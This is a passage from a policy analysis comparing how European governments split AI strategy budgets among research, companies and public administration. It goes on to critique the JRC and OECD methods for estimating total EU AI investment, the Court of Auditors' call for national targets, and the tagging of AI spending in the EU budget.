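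The research groups were better at finding extra money. For every euro from the programme, they raised €2.50 from other sources in 2020 and €3.40 in 2022. Most of this was public money, so it is weak evidence that the programme attracted private investment. Some of it may also appear in the regular Flemish research budget, which is much larger than the AI plan.

### Flanders with its regular research money

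The OECD puts Flemish AI investment in 2024 at €153.5 million. The AI policy plan accounts for €35 million, and the other €118.5 million comes from regular funding for research and innovation. Of the regular funding, the innovation agency VLAIO provides about €97 million for innovation projects, and the research foundation FWO provides about €22 million for academic research.

It is unclear how the €35 million is divided, so this table applies the 2019 proportions by beneficiary. On that assumption, research gets €13.3 million of the plan.

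| What counts | Research | Companies | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy plan only | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Plan and regular funding, all of the latter as research | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Plan and regular funding, with VLAIO's part as company support | 23% | 74% | 3% |

In the second row, research gets the €13.3 million plus the full €118.5 million, or €131.8 million of €153.5 million. In the third row, it gets only the €13.3 million and FWO's €22 million.

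The third row is the best estimate of the split by beneficiary, because VLAIO's task is to help businesses innovate. The second row counts everything labelled "research and innovation" as research. The split by recipient is probably between the two, since companies can carry out VLAIO projects alone or with research institutions.

The OECD's figures for Flanders don't fully agree. *Make the European Union the right place*, another chapter of the same survey, gives €73 million a year for AI innovation instead of €97 million. Research's share in the third row would be 26 per cent with that figure and the chapter's €20 million for academic research, so the difference matters little. A table in the Belgian country note also assigns €35 million a year to the research programme alone. This is most likely an error, because the text gives the same sum for the whole plan and the programme started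 with only about €12 million.

Flanders' rank by spending per head also depends on the choice of total. The policy plan comes to about €5 per inhabitant, a little more than Malta's AI budget and less than Germany's. Adding the regular funding raises the figure to about €22.50, just below Estonia's.

### Slovenia and the Netherlands: little to divide

For Slovenia's 2021–2025 programme, the OECD gives the total of €112.7 million and the part from the RRF, but no breakdown by purpose or recipient. One Slovenian AI project it names is a competence centre with €2 million a year, which would be 9 per cent of the programme's yearly average if the centre is part of the programme. The centre supports research, innovation and the use of AI in smaller companies, so its funding can't be counted under only one of the three shares.

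The OECD also mentions three Slovenian research and technology programmes, on robotic factories, language processing and early-stage technologies such as AI and semiconductors, but gives no sums for them. The programmes suggest that research matters in Slovenia, but they don't show its share of the money. The successor strategy, adopted in March 2026, runs to 2030. It is unclear how much money it includes and who will receive it.

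The Netherlands funds an AI programme through its National Growth Fund, a public fund for long-term investment. The OECD's budget table has no figure for it, so this comparison leaves out the programme's current status and how it divides its money between companies, public administration and research.

Other Dutch figures are only partial substitutes. ROBUST, a consortium for trustworthy AI, has €45 million over ten years and 54 partners from universities, companies and civil society. The government announced €64 million in spending for 2019. If that total included the €18 million supercomputer for researchers, research would have received at least 28 per cent, because the other Dutch funding also included research projects.

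To reduce dependence on others, the Dutch government has since chosen to invest €120 million in AI infrastructure, safety and support for smaller companies, according to IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026). It is unclear how the money is divided among the three purposes, how many years it covers and whether any comes from the Growth Fund.

### Nine cases in one table

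In this table, P means planned, C committed and S spent. An empty cell means that the share can't be calculated from the available figures. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Package | Sorted by | Companies | Public administration | Research | Other or unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders, €32 million a year from 2019 | Recipient | 13% P | 0% P | 50% P | 38% P |
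| Flanders, same package | Beneficiary | 47% P | 0% P | 38% P | 15% P |
| France, €1,272 million, 2018–2022 | Recipient | 9% C | 16% C | 46% C | 29% C |
| France, same package | Beneficiary | 22% C | 16% C | 34% C | 29% C |
| Denmark, DKK 575 million from 2019 | Both | 3% P | 35% P | 51% P | 10% P |
| Estonia, €85 million, 2024–2026 | Recipient | | 35–49% P | | 51–65% P |
| Estonia, same package | Beneficiary | | 49% P | | 51% P |
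| Spain, €540 million, 2021–2026 | Recipient | | 1% P | At least 20% P | Up to 79% P |
| Germany, €1,540 million, 2022–2023 | Beneficiary | 14% S | | 49% S | 37% S |
| Italy, €800 million, 2024–2026 | | | | | |
| Slovenia, €112.7 million, 2021–2025 | | | | | |
| Netherlands, total unknown | | | | | |

We show the first phase of France's strategy because we can sort it both ways. The two rows differ only in where we count the applied research institutes' €160 million for work with companies. France's fourth column is entirely defence.

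The Danish total combines the strategy's own earmark, the research money, the fund for municipalities and regions, and the small pool for AI companies. These four amounts cover different numbers of years. There is no reason in their published purposes to assign any of the money to a different beneficiary.

Estonia's lower figure applies if companies receive all of the €12 million for AI projects in public bodies. Spain's figure in the fourth column is large because it includes the joint research "missions" and the grants to smaller companies.

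The table marks only Germany's figures as spent, because they describe past federal investment. This makes Germany harder to compare with the others, because budgeted and actual shares can differ. In the second phase of the French strategy, for example, research had a much smaller share of the payments than of the budget. The research share in a German plan might also have differed from the one in the table.

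### How much the ranking depends on the choices

When the money is classified by who receives it, research gets 51 per cent in Denmark, 50 per cent in Flanders and 46 per cent in France. These shares are too close to rank with confidence. Counting the Flemish colleges as intermediaries instead of research bodies would lower the Flemish share by six points and put Flanders behind France.

The research shares differ more when the money is counted by beneficiary. Denmark's is still 51 per cent, followed by Germany's at 49, Flanders' at 38 and France's at 34. The shares for Flanders and France fall because both pay research bodies and intermediaries to help companies, and their accounts are detailed enough to show it. Denmark may do the same with some of its research money, but we cannot see this in its accounts.

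The choice of what belongs in the package matters even more. This table gives the lowest and highest research shares that result from choices a reasonable analyst could make:

| | Lowest research share | Highest research share |
|---|---|---|
| Flanders | 23%, with VLAIO's regular funding as company support | 86%, with all regular funding as research |
| Denmark | 25%, with technology services for businesses included | 79%, without these services and the municipal fund |
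| France | 34%, by beneficiary | 65%, by recipient and without defence |
| Germany | 49%, if none of the money in the fourth column is research | 75%, if all the unassigned money is research |

The Danish minimum includes more than DKK 600 million that technology institutes receive for services to businesses. Counting this money raises the companies' share by beneficiary from 3 to 53 per cent. The services cover much more than AI, but so do the municipal fund and the research money, so leaving out only the services is hard to justify.

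Depending on these choices, any of the four cases can rank first or last. An analyst who used a different rule for each country could produce almost any ranking from figures that each look defensible. Using one rule for all countries prevents this but leaves open which rule is right.

### Differences that survive both sortings

In France, research bodies received more money than companies did, and research also has a larger share than companies when the money is sorted by beneficiary, at 34 per cent against 22 per cent. Research is also ahead of companies in Denmark for the package in the main table, but not if we add the technology services. We can sort Germany's money only by purpose, but research is ahead there too, however the unassigned money is divided.

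Flanders is the clearest exception, since companies have the largest share there when the money is sorted by beneficiary. The company share is also higher in Flanders than in France, at 13 per cent against 9 by recipient and 47 per cent against 22 by beneficiary. The difference by recipient is small, but the difference by beneficiary is large enough to suggest that the Flemish plan aimed more at companies than the French one did.

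Estonia's public administration gets a much larger share than Spain's or Flanders', however we classify the spending. Even if we leave out the €9.8 million competence centre, which also serves companies and researchers, and count the €12 million of project money as going to companies, Estonia's administration gets 23 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in France. But if we count the French armed forces ministry as public administration, France's share rises to 45 per cent, and whether Estonia's is larger depends on how we classify Estonia's spending.

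These differences are between the packages in the table and don't necessarily reflect overall government spending. Flanders and Spain both support AI in public services through other programmes, so their low shares for administration are partly due to which programmes the table includes.

### What might explain the differences

The table shows no clear link between a country's size and its research share. Small countries might be expected to spend less on research because they can buy technology developed elsewhere, or more because even one good institute needs a minimum budget. By beneficiary, however, Denmark has almost the same research share as Germany, and Flanders almost the same as France. Size fits the administration shares a little better, since Estonia and Denmark have the highest ones, but the plan for Flanders, which is also small, includes no money for administration.

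Existing research strength is a more interesting explanation because governments use it to justify opposite decisions. A government with good laboratories can give them more money to stay ahead, or decide that they already do well and spend the money on helping companies use the results. In Flanders, the advisory council VARIO welcomed the AI money in 2018 but wanted most of it to meet the needs of companies, public authorities and non-profit organisations, with the region's research expertise as a means to that end. If we sort the final plan's spending by beneficiary, it largely follows this reasoning.

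The French government used a similar argument for the second phase of its strategy but still gave research most of the budget. A country's research strength may influence its government's stated goals, but it doesn't predict how the government divides the money.

It is hard to test whether the source of the money affects how countries divide it, because the two packages that depend most on the RRF, Spain's and Slovenia's, have the weakest breakdowns. But the source does affect what a research share can pay for. The Flemish government made its AI funding a recurring part of the budget, which suits a programme that spends nearly three quarters of its money on staff. Spain's university chairs depend on temporary money. Two countries could therefore report the same research share but have very different numbers of researchers ten years later.

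According to the OECD, recent strategies have gradually moved from building up research towards getting companies and public services to use AI. France and Spain fit this trend. Companies' share roughly doubled between France's first two phases, and the public sector is more visible in Spain's second package than in its first. But Flanders gave companies the largest share by beneficiary as early as 2019, so a strategy's date doesn't reliably explain differences between countries.

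Another explanation fits the table at least as well, namely that a plan mostly contains money from the departments that run it. In Flanders, the agency VLAIO and the department for the economy and innovation lead the plan, which funds research and companies but not public administration. In Estonia, the government's chief data officer oversees the strategy, and most of the budgeted measures are for public bodies. In Germany, the research ministry controls about half of federal AI money, and research makes up about half of the German total.

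These are only three cases, and a government's priorities may determine which ministry runs its AI strategy. A government that cares most about industry will probably put its economics ministry in charge. A country that moved its strategy from one ministry to another without changing its policy would provide a better test. If the shares changed but universities, companies and public bodies still received the same amounts overall, the difference would be due to bookkeeping.

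## Estimates of all public and private AI investment in the EU

The OECD estimates that all AI investment in the EU, public and private, came to €257 billion in 2023. The twelve yearly AI budgets that governments reported to the OECD add up to €2.2 billion at most. The estimate shows who spends money on AI, with or without the state's help, while the strategy budgets show whom governments support.

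If a furniture maker buys an AI system for €50,000 and the government pays €15,000 of the price, the strategy's accounts show €15,000 of support for companies, while a complete record of AI investment shows €50,000 of spending by a private company. Without the grant, the same purchase would add nothing to the strategy's accounts but still add €50,000 to the complete record. A high private share of AI investment therefore doesn't mean that governments favour companies.

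### How the estimates work

National accounts do not yet show AI as a separate item, so researchers estimate AI investment by multiplying a broad category of spending, such as software, by an AI intensity coefficient, the fraction of that category they count as AI. They do this for the public and private sectors in each country and add up the results.

Two researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published this method in 2020. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, adapted it for the OECD. Their coefficients come from indicators that are available for every member state:

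| Spending category | What the coefficient measures | Average of 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of IT specialists | University places in programmes with AI content, relative to the number of IT specialists | 15.6% |
| Software, hardware and telecoms equipment | AI patents relative to information technology (IT) patents | 27.9% |
| Research and development | Mean of two shares: AI in all patents and AI in all scientific publications | 3.1% and 14.0% |
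| Staff training, brand, design and company organisation | AI patents relative to all patents | 3.1% |
| Pay of university teachers | AI degree programmes relative to all programmes | 0.4% |

For example, Germany invested about €29.6 billion in software and databases in 2023, and its AI patents equalled 20.5 per cent of its IT patents. Multiplying the two gives €6.1 billion of AI investment in this category.

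This method works only if patents reflect which products are on sale, and those products reflect what customers buy. Both assumptions are doubtful. A company may patent an AI technique that it never sells, and developers often publish AI software openly without patenting it. Only around 8 per cent of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2023. These were probably larger companies with big software budgets, but a fifth of German software spending still looks high for AI.

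### Two sets of results

The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* (2021) estimated AI investment in the EU at €7.9–9 billion in 2019, 41 per cent of it from the public sector. The next *AI Watch* report (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022) raised the estimate to €12.7–16 billion for 2020, with a public share of 33 per cent.

Investment grew more slowly than these totals suggest. Evas and colleagues put the growth in 2020 at 20–28 per cent, which implies €10.6–12.5 billion for 2019, well above the earlier estimate. They had recalculated the older years and now used publications as well as patents to estimate research. The revision may also account for part of the fall in the public share, because it raised the private share for 2019 from 59 to 65 per cent.

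Fonteneau and colleagues arrive at €257 billion for 2023, with a range of €220–294 billion. The private sector accounts for €188 billion (73 per cent) and the public sector for €69 billion (27 per cent). This table compares their main estimate with the upper end of the JRC's range:

| Category | JRC, 2020 | OECD, 2023 | OECD figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills (mostly pay of IT specialists) | €5.5 billion | €105.3 billion | 19 |
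| Software, data and equipment | €4.6 billion | €95.4 billion | 21 |
| Research and development | €4.8 billion | €33.4 billion | 7 |
| Brand, design and company organisation | €1.1 billion | €22.9 billion | 21 |
| Total | €16.0 billion | €257.0 billion | 16 |

Three years of growth cannot explain the gap between the JRC and OECD estimates. If investment had grown by 51 per cent a year, the fastest rate the JRC found, €16 billion in 2020 would have become €55 billion in 2023. If we work back from the growth rates in the OECD paper, software and research alone already came to about €57 billion in 2019 by its method, at least six times what the JRC first estimated for all categories together.

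Most of the gap comes from the coefficients. For software and equipment, the JRC used the average worldwide share of AI patents in IT patents over 2010–2018, 1.31 per cent, for every country. Applying this share to the €29.6 billion of German software gives €390 million instead of €6.1 billion. The OECD used each country's own patents in 2021 and a different definition of an AI patent, based on patent classes as well as keywords.

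The two coefficients for IT specialists differ just as much. The JRC compared the number of recent AI graduates with all IT specialists and got an average of 1.05 per cent. The OECD's average is 15.6 per cent because it counts places in any university programme with AI content. A student on such a programme may take one machine-learning course and never work on AI. The gap is smallest for research, where both organisations used national patents and publications.

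The true figure for 2023 is probably between the two methods' estimates. The JRC's patent figures end in 2018, before generative AI, so they are likely to be too low for recent years. But a worldwide coefficient suits software better than a national one, because companies buy software from other countries. For example, a Slovak firm can use American AI even if nobody in Slovakia has patented any.

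The two methods give more similar results when comparing the EU with the United States. For the categories with American data, the JRC found twice as much AI investment in the US as in the EU in 2020. In the OECD's figures for research, software and equipment, US investment was 2.4 times the EU's in 2023. Errors that change both figures by the same proportion cancel out in a ratio, but errors caused by differences in patent law do not.

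### Zero in Slovenia, more than everything in Lithuania

Slovenia's total is €69 million, only about three times the yearly average of its government's own AI programme. Estonia's is €1.07 billion, although it has fewer inhabitants. Slovenia's total is so low because both of its patent coefficients and its coefficient for IT specialists are zero. Taken literally, these zeros mean that no Slovenian company or public body bought AI software or paid an AI specialist in 2023. Almost all of the €69 million is for research, where publications keep the coefficient above zero.

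Lithuania's estimated investment in AI software is larger than its total software investment. The researchers multiply about €1.3 billion of software investment by the ratio of AI patents to IT patents, which is 133 per cent in Lithuania, and get €1.7 billion of AI software. The ratio can exceed 100 per cent because the definition of an AI patent includes some that are not IT patents.

Such results may come from very small patent counts. Lithuania's two patent coefficients, 1.333 and 0.082, could result from four AI patents, three IT patents and 49 patents in total. The paper doesn't give the counts, but if they are this small, one more AI patent that is not an IT patent would add about €800 million to the estimate of Lithuania's AI investment.

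Romania has no AI patents in the data either, but its coefficient for IT specialists is 57 per cent, the highest in the EU, so specialists' pay makes up €3.6 billion of its €3.8 billion total. When Fonteneau and colleagues tried alternative coefficients that rely less on patents, Romania's total rose by 77 per cent, while Lithuania's fell by 36 per cent and France's by 17 per cent. Slovenia's rose only to €94 million. The EU total changed by 6 per cent, because increases in some countries offset part of the decreases in others.

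The published range of €220–294 billion captures little of this uncertainty. The researchers raised and lowered each coefficient by a percentage based on how much it varies between countries. This procedure leaves coefficients of zero unchanged, so Slovenia has the narrowest range, plus or minus 2.4 per cent, although its estimate is among the least believable.

Ireland ranks first per head in both series, with more than €1,600 a year in the OECD series. Evas and colleagues attribute the large Irish figures to multinational companies that move assets or sales income to their Irish subsidiaries. The money may therefore be recorded in Ireland even though the AI work happens elsewhere.

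### What the public €69 billion consists of

The public part of the OECD estimate contains little that a national AI strategy would list:

| Public AI investment, 2023 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of IT specialists | €48.5 billion | 70% |
| Software, hardware and telecoms equipment | €11.9 billion | 17% |
| Research and development | €5.4 billion | 8% |
| Organisation, design and brand | €1.9 billion | 3% |
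| Staff training | €1.1 billion | 2% |
| Pay of university teachers | €0.3 billion | Under 1% |

Research makes up 8 per cent of the public money in this estimate, compared with about half of the money in the Danish and German packages. These figures are compatible because a strategy budget contains the projects a government chose to fund, whereas the estimate includes costs such as part of the salary of a hospital's IT technician.

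Fonteneau and colleagues also define "public" in an unusual way, by industry. Public administration and defence, education, and health and social work are public, and all other industries are private. A private clinic therefore counts as public, and the state-owned electricity company EDF counts as private. Research institutes outside universities usually belong to a separate industry, scientific research, so even a fully state-funded institute can count as private. The €5.4 billion is probably too low as a measure of publicly funded AI research.

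The figure for IT specialists is surprising because the three public industries account for 48 per cent of all AI specialists' pay, even though software firms, banks and manufacturers are all on the private side. The paper explains how the researchers estimated pay per worker in each sector, but not how they divided the specialists between the sectors. Counting every specialist once in each sector would produce a similar result. If that happened, and 15 per cent of specialists actually work in the three industries, the public total would be about €28 billion instead of €69 billion.

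Salaries and software investment may also overlap. Say a bank pays a programmer €80,000 a year, and the programmer spends half their time writing AI software that the bank will use for years. National accounts record roughly €40,000 as investment in software. The OECD method adds software investment to the programmer's full pay, so a cost of €80,000 can appear as €120,000. The paper describes no correction for this overlap either.

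Missing data have a smaller effect on the estimates. For German hardware and telecoms equipment, the national totals were available but the public share was not, so the researchers used the average split in Austria and Sweden. This affects only the public-private split of these items, which make up 9 per cent of Germany's €59.2 billion. The researchers filled gaps for Poland in the same way, using Czech and Slovak data.

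### Has the EU reached €20 billion?

Whether the EU has met the Commission's 2018 targets depends on the method:

| Target | JRC method | OECD method |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion in total, 2018–2020 | Met, with about €31–37 billion | Met, with over €57 billion in 2019 alone |
| €20 billion a year | 64–80% reached in 2020 | Exceeded almost 13 times in 2023 |
| €7 billion a year of public money | At most €5.2 billion in 2020 | €69 billion in 2023 |

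The methods agree only on the first row, and Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments* also reported that the EU had met this part of the target. For the yearly target, the JRC has published no estimate for any year after 2020. In 2021 it expected investment to reach €22.4 billion by 2025, and in 2022 it raised that figure to more than €30 billion. If growth had continued at the 2020 rate, investment would have passed €20 billion between 2021 and 2023.

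The OECD's method puts EU investment in software, data and equipment alone at about €20 billion in 2015. By that measure, the EU had already reached the target three years before the Commission set it, so the target couldn't guide policy. The JRC's method is closer to what the Commission had in mind, since the Commission was responding to estimates that put private investment at a few billion euros. But the Commission never defined what should count, so neither method is the official test.

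### The auditors' case for national targets

The European Court of Auditors began its 2024 argument for national targets with the claim that the EU is falling behind. It said the AI investment gap with the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. This matches the JRC's figures of €21.2 billion for the US and €10.7 billion for the EU. The OECD's narrower comparison for 2023 puts the gap at €185 billion. Both methods support the claim that the EU invests less, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

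The next premise is that the EU can't reach a common target unless member states contribute, and that nobody had settled how much each would provide. In its reply, the European Commission did not dispute this and agreed that member states have "a major responsibility" for the total.

The auditors also argued that existing coordination was too weak to fill the gap, because the Commission lacked the necessary powers and information. The Commission disagreed, pointing out that 23 states had adopted strategies and that it had set up an expert group in 2022 and an AI Office in 2024. This answers only part of the criticism, because a state can adopt a strategy and attend meetings without disclosing how much it will invest.

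The auditors called the 2018 target outdated. The Commission conceded that it "can no longer serve as a benchmark", since generative AI had changed the scale of investment. It promised a new EU target but rejected national ones.

The member states gave their view in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), which their finance ministers approved that November. They mostly sided with the Commission:

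| Recommendation | Deadline | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess the EU target | Mid-2025 | Accepted | Agreed, and asked for a revised Coordinated Plan |
| Agree national targets | End of 2024 | Rejected | Warned against prescriptive national targets |
| Monitor the plan regularly | From 2025 | Accepted | Welcomed the new monitoring |
| Tag AI spending across the EU budget | End of 2025 | Rejected | Preferred to put more effort into using project results |
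| Set AI-specific performance indicators | End of 2025 | Rejected | Agreed that measurable indicators are needed, and asked for a review |

The Commission's main objection to national targets is that 27 governments would all put money into popular fields such as generative AI and neglect others. It would rather pool resources, as EuroHPC JU does with supercomputers. But a target for how much a country invests doesn't determine what it invests in. If contributions to joint projects counted, a small state could meet its target by helping to pay for a shared supercomputer.

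Measurement is a more serious obstacle. If Slovenia and Lithuania had targets and the Commission checked them with the OECD's method, Slovenia could spend heavily on AI software without any of it counting, while Lithuania could meet its target by filing a few patents. If governments reported their own spending instead, they could relabel ordinary IT budgets as AI. National targets would only work with common rules on what counts, which the Commission also rejected. The auditors' argument is therefore sound but incomplete, because their two recommendations depend on each other.

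The Commission has kept at least part of its promise on monitoring by working with the OECD on the 2024 survey of national strategies and on the investment estimates. It intended to base the new target on those estimates, but it is unclear whether it has set the target, which was due in mid-2025. If the Commission uses the OECD's method, a meaningful target will have to be far above €20 billion.

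The €200 billion announced in February 2025 has become the best-known figure. Open Future calls it a tenfold increase on the 2018 ambition, but that target was €20 billion a year, while the private part of the €200 billion is spread over five years. If the public part is too, the total comes to €40 billion a year, which is twice the old target but less than the OECD's estimate of what the EU already invests in a single year.

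### Tagging AI in the EU budget

Instead of estimating AI spending from patents, public bodies could mark each grant or loan as AI when they approve it, then add up the marked sums. The Commission already does this for research projects in Horizon Europe, its main research programme. It used the results to report putting more than €3 billion into AI calls in 2021–2022 from Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe programme, above its goal of €1 billion a year.

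The European Commission declined to extend the tagging of AI spending to the whole EU budget because the EU institutions had agreed to track only climate, biodiversity and gender equality spending in 2021–2027. It argued that tagging would be unworkable without a legal duty to supply the data and would create more paperwork for recipients. Tagging would add some work, but for many grants this could be as little as one extra box on a form that applicants already fill in.

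Without a common method, each EU database has its own system, as Open Future found in June 2026:

- Software sorts Horizon Europe projects by scientific subject, and staff check the results.
- The Commission's payment records show AI only as the name of one budget line in the Digital Europe programme.
- The European Investment Fund, which invests in private funds, can give one fund several labels, such as AI and quantum computing. Anyone who adds up the totals by label may count the same money twice.
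- The regional and social funds have no code for AI, and neither does the European Investment Bank's project list. A researcher has to search the project descriptions for keywords.

Regional and social funds matter most for national strategies, because governments use them to pay for some of their AI measures, such as the German advice centres for smaller companies.

Even if all AI spending were labelled correctly, the data would not always show who benefits. The European Investment Bank lends to ordinary banks, which lend the money on to smaller companies, but it publishes only the names of the banks. The European Investment Fund names the companies its partner funds have invested in under one EU programme, but not the amounts. Governments have to publish only their 100 largest final recipients of RRF money, so a €10,000 AI voucher for a workshop would not appear on the list.

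### AI in the national accounts from 2029 or 2030

In March 2025, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new international standard for national accounts, the first to include AI. The standard creates an asset class for computer software "including artificial intelligence systems" and lists AI as a separate item within it. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national figures by 2029 or 2030, with tentative ones from some countries before then.

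The new figures will cover much less than the current estimates. Suppose a company spends €1 million on its own AI system: €600,000 on developers, €300,000 on preparing training data and €100,000 on a regular data service. Under the guidance for the new standard, only the €600,000 counts as investment in AI, before any mark-up. The training data count as a separate asset, and the data service is a running cost. A chatbot subscription does not count as investment.

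Statisticians will value such AI systems mainly by what they cost to develop, so a system that cost little will be recorded as a small investment even if it turns out to be very valuable. But statisticians will no longer need patents to estimate how much software is AI, so the estimate for a country like Slovenia will not be zero just because nobody there filed one. National accounts also divide investment by industry, so they could eventually show how much AI public administrations and companies develop or buy. They will not show how much of a company's investment came from a government grant.
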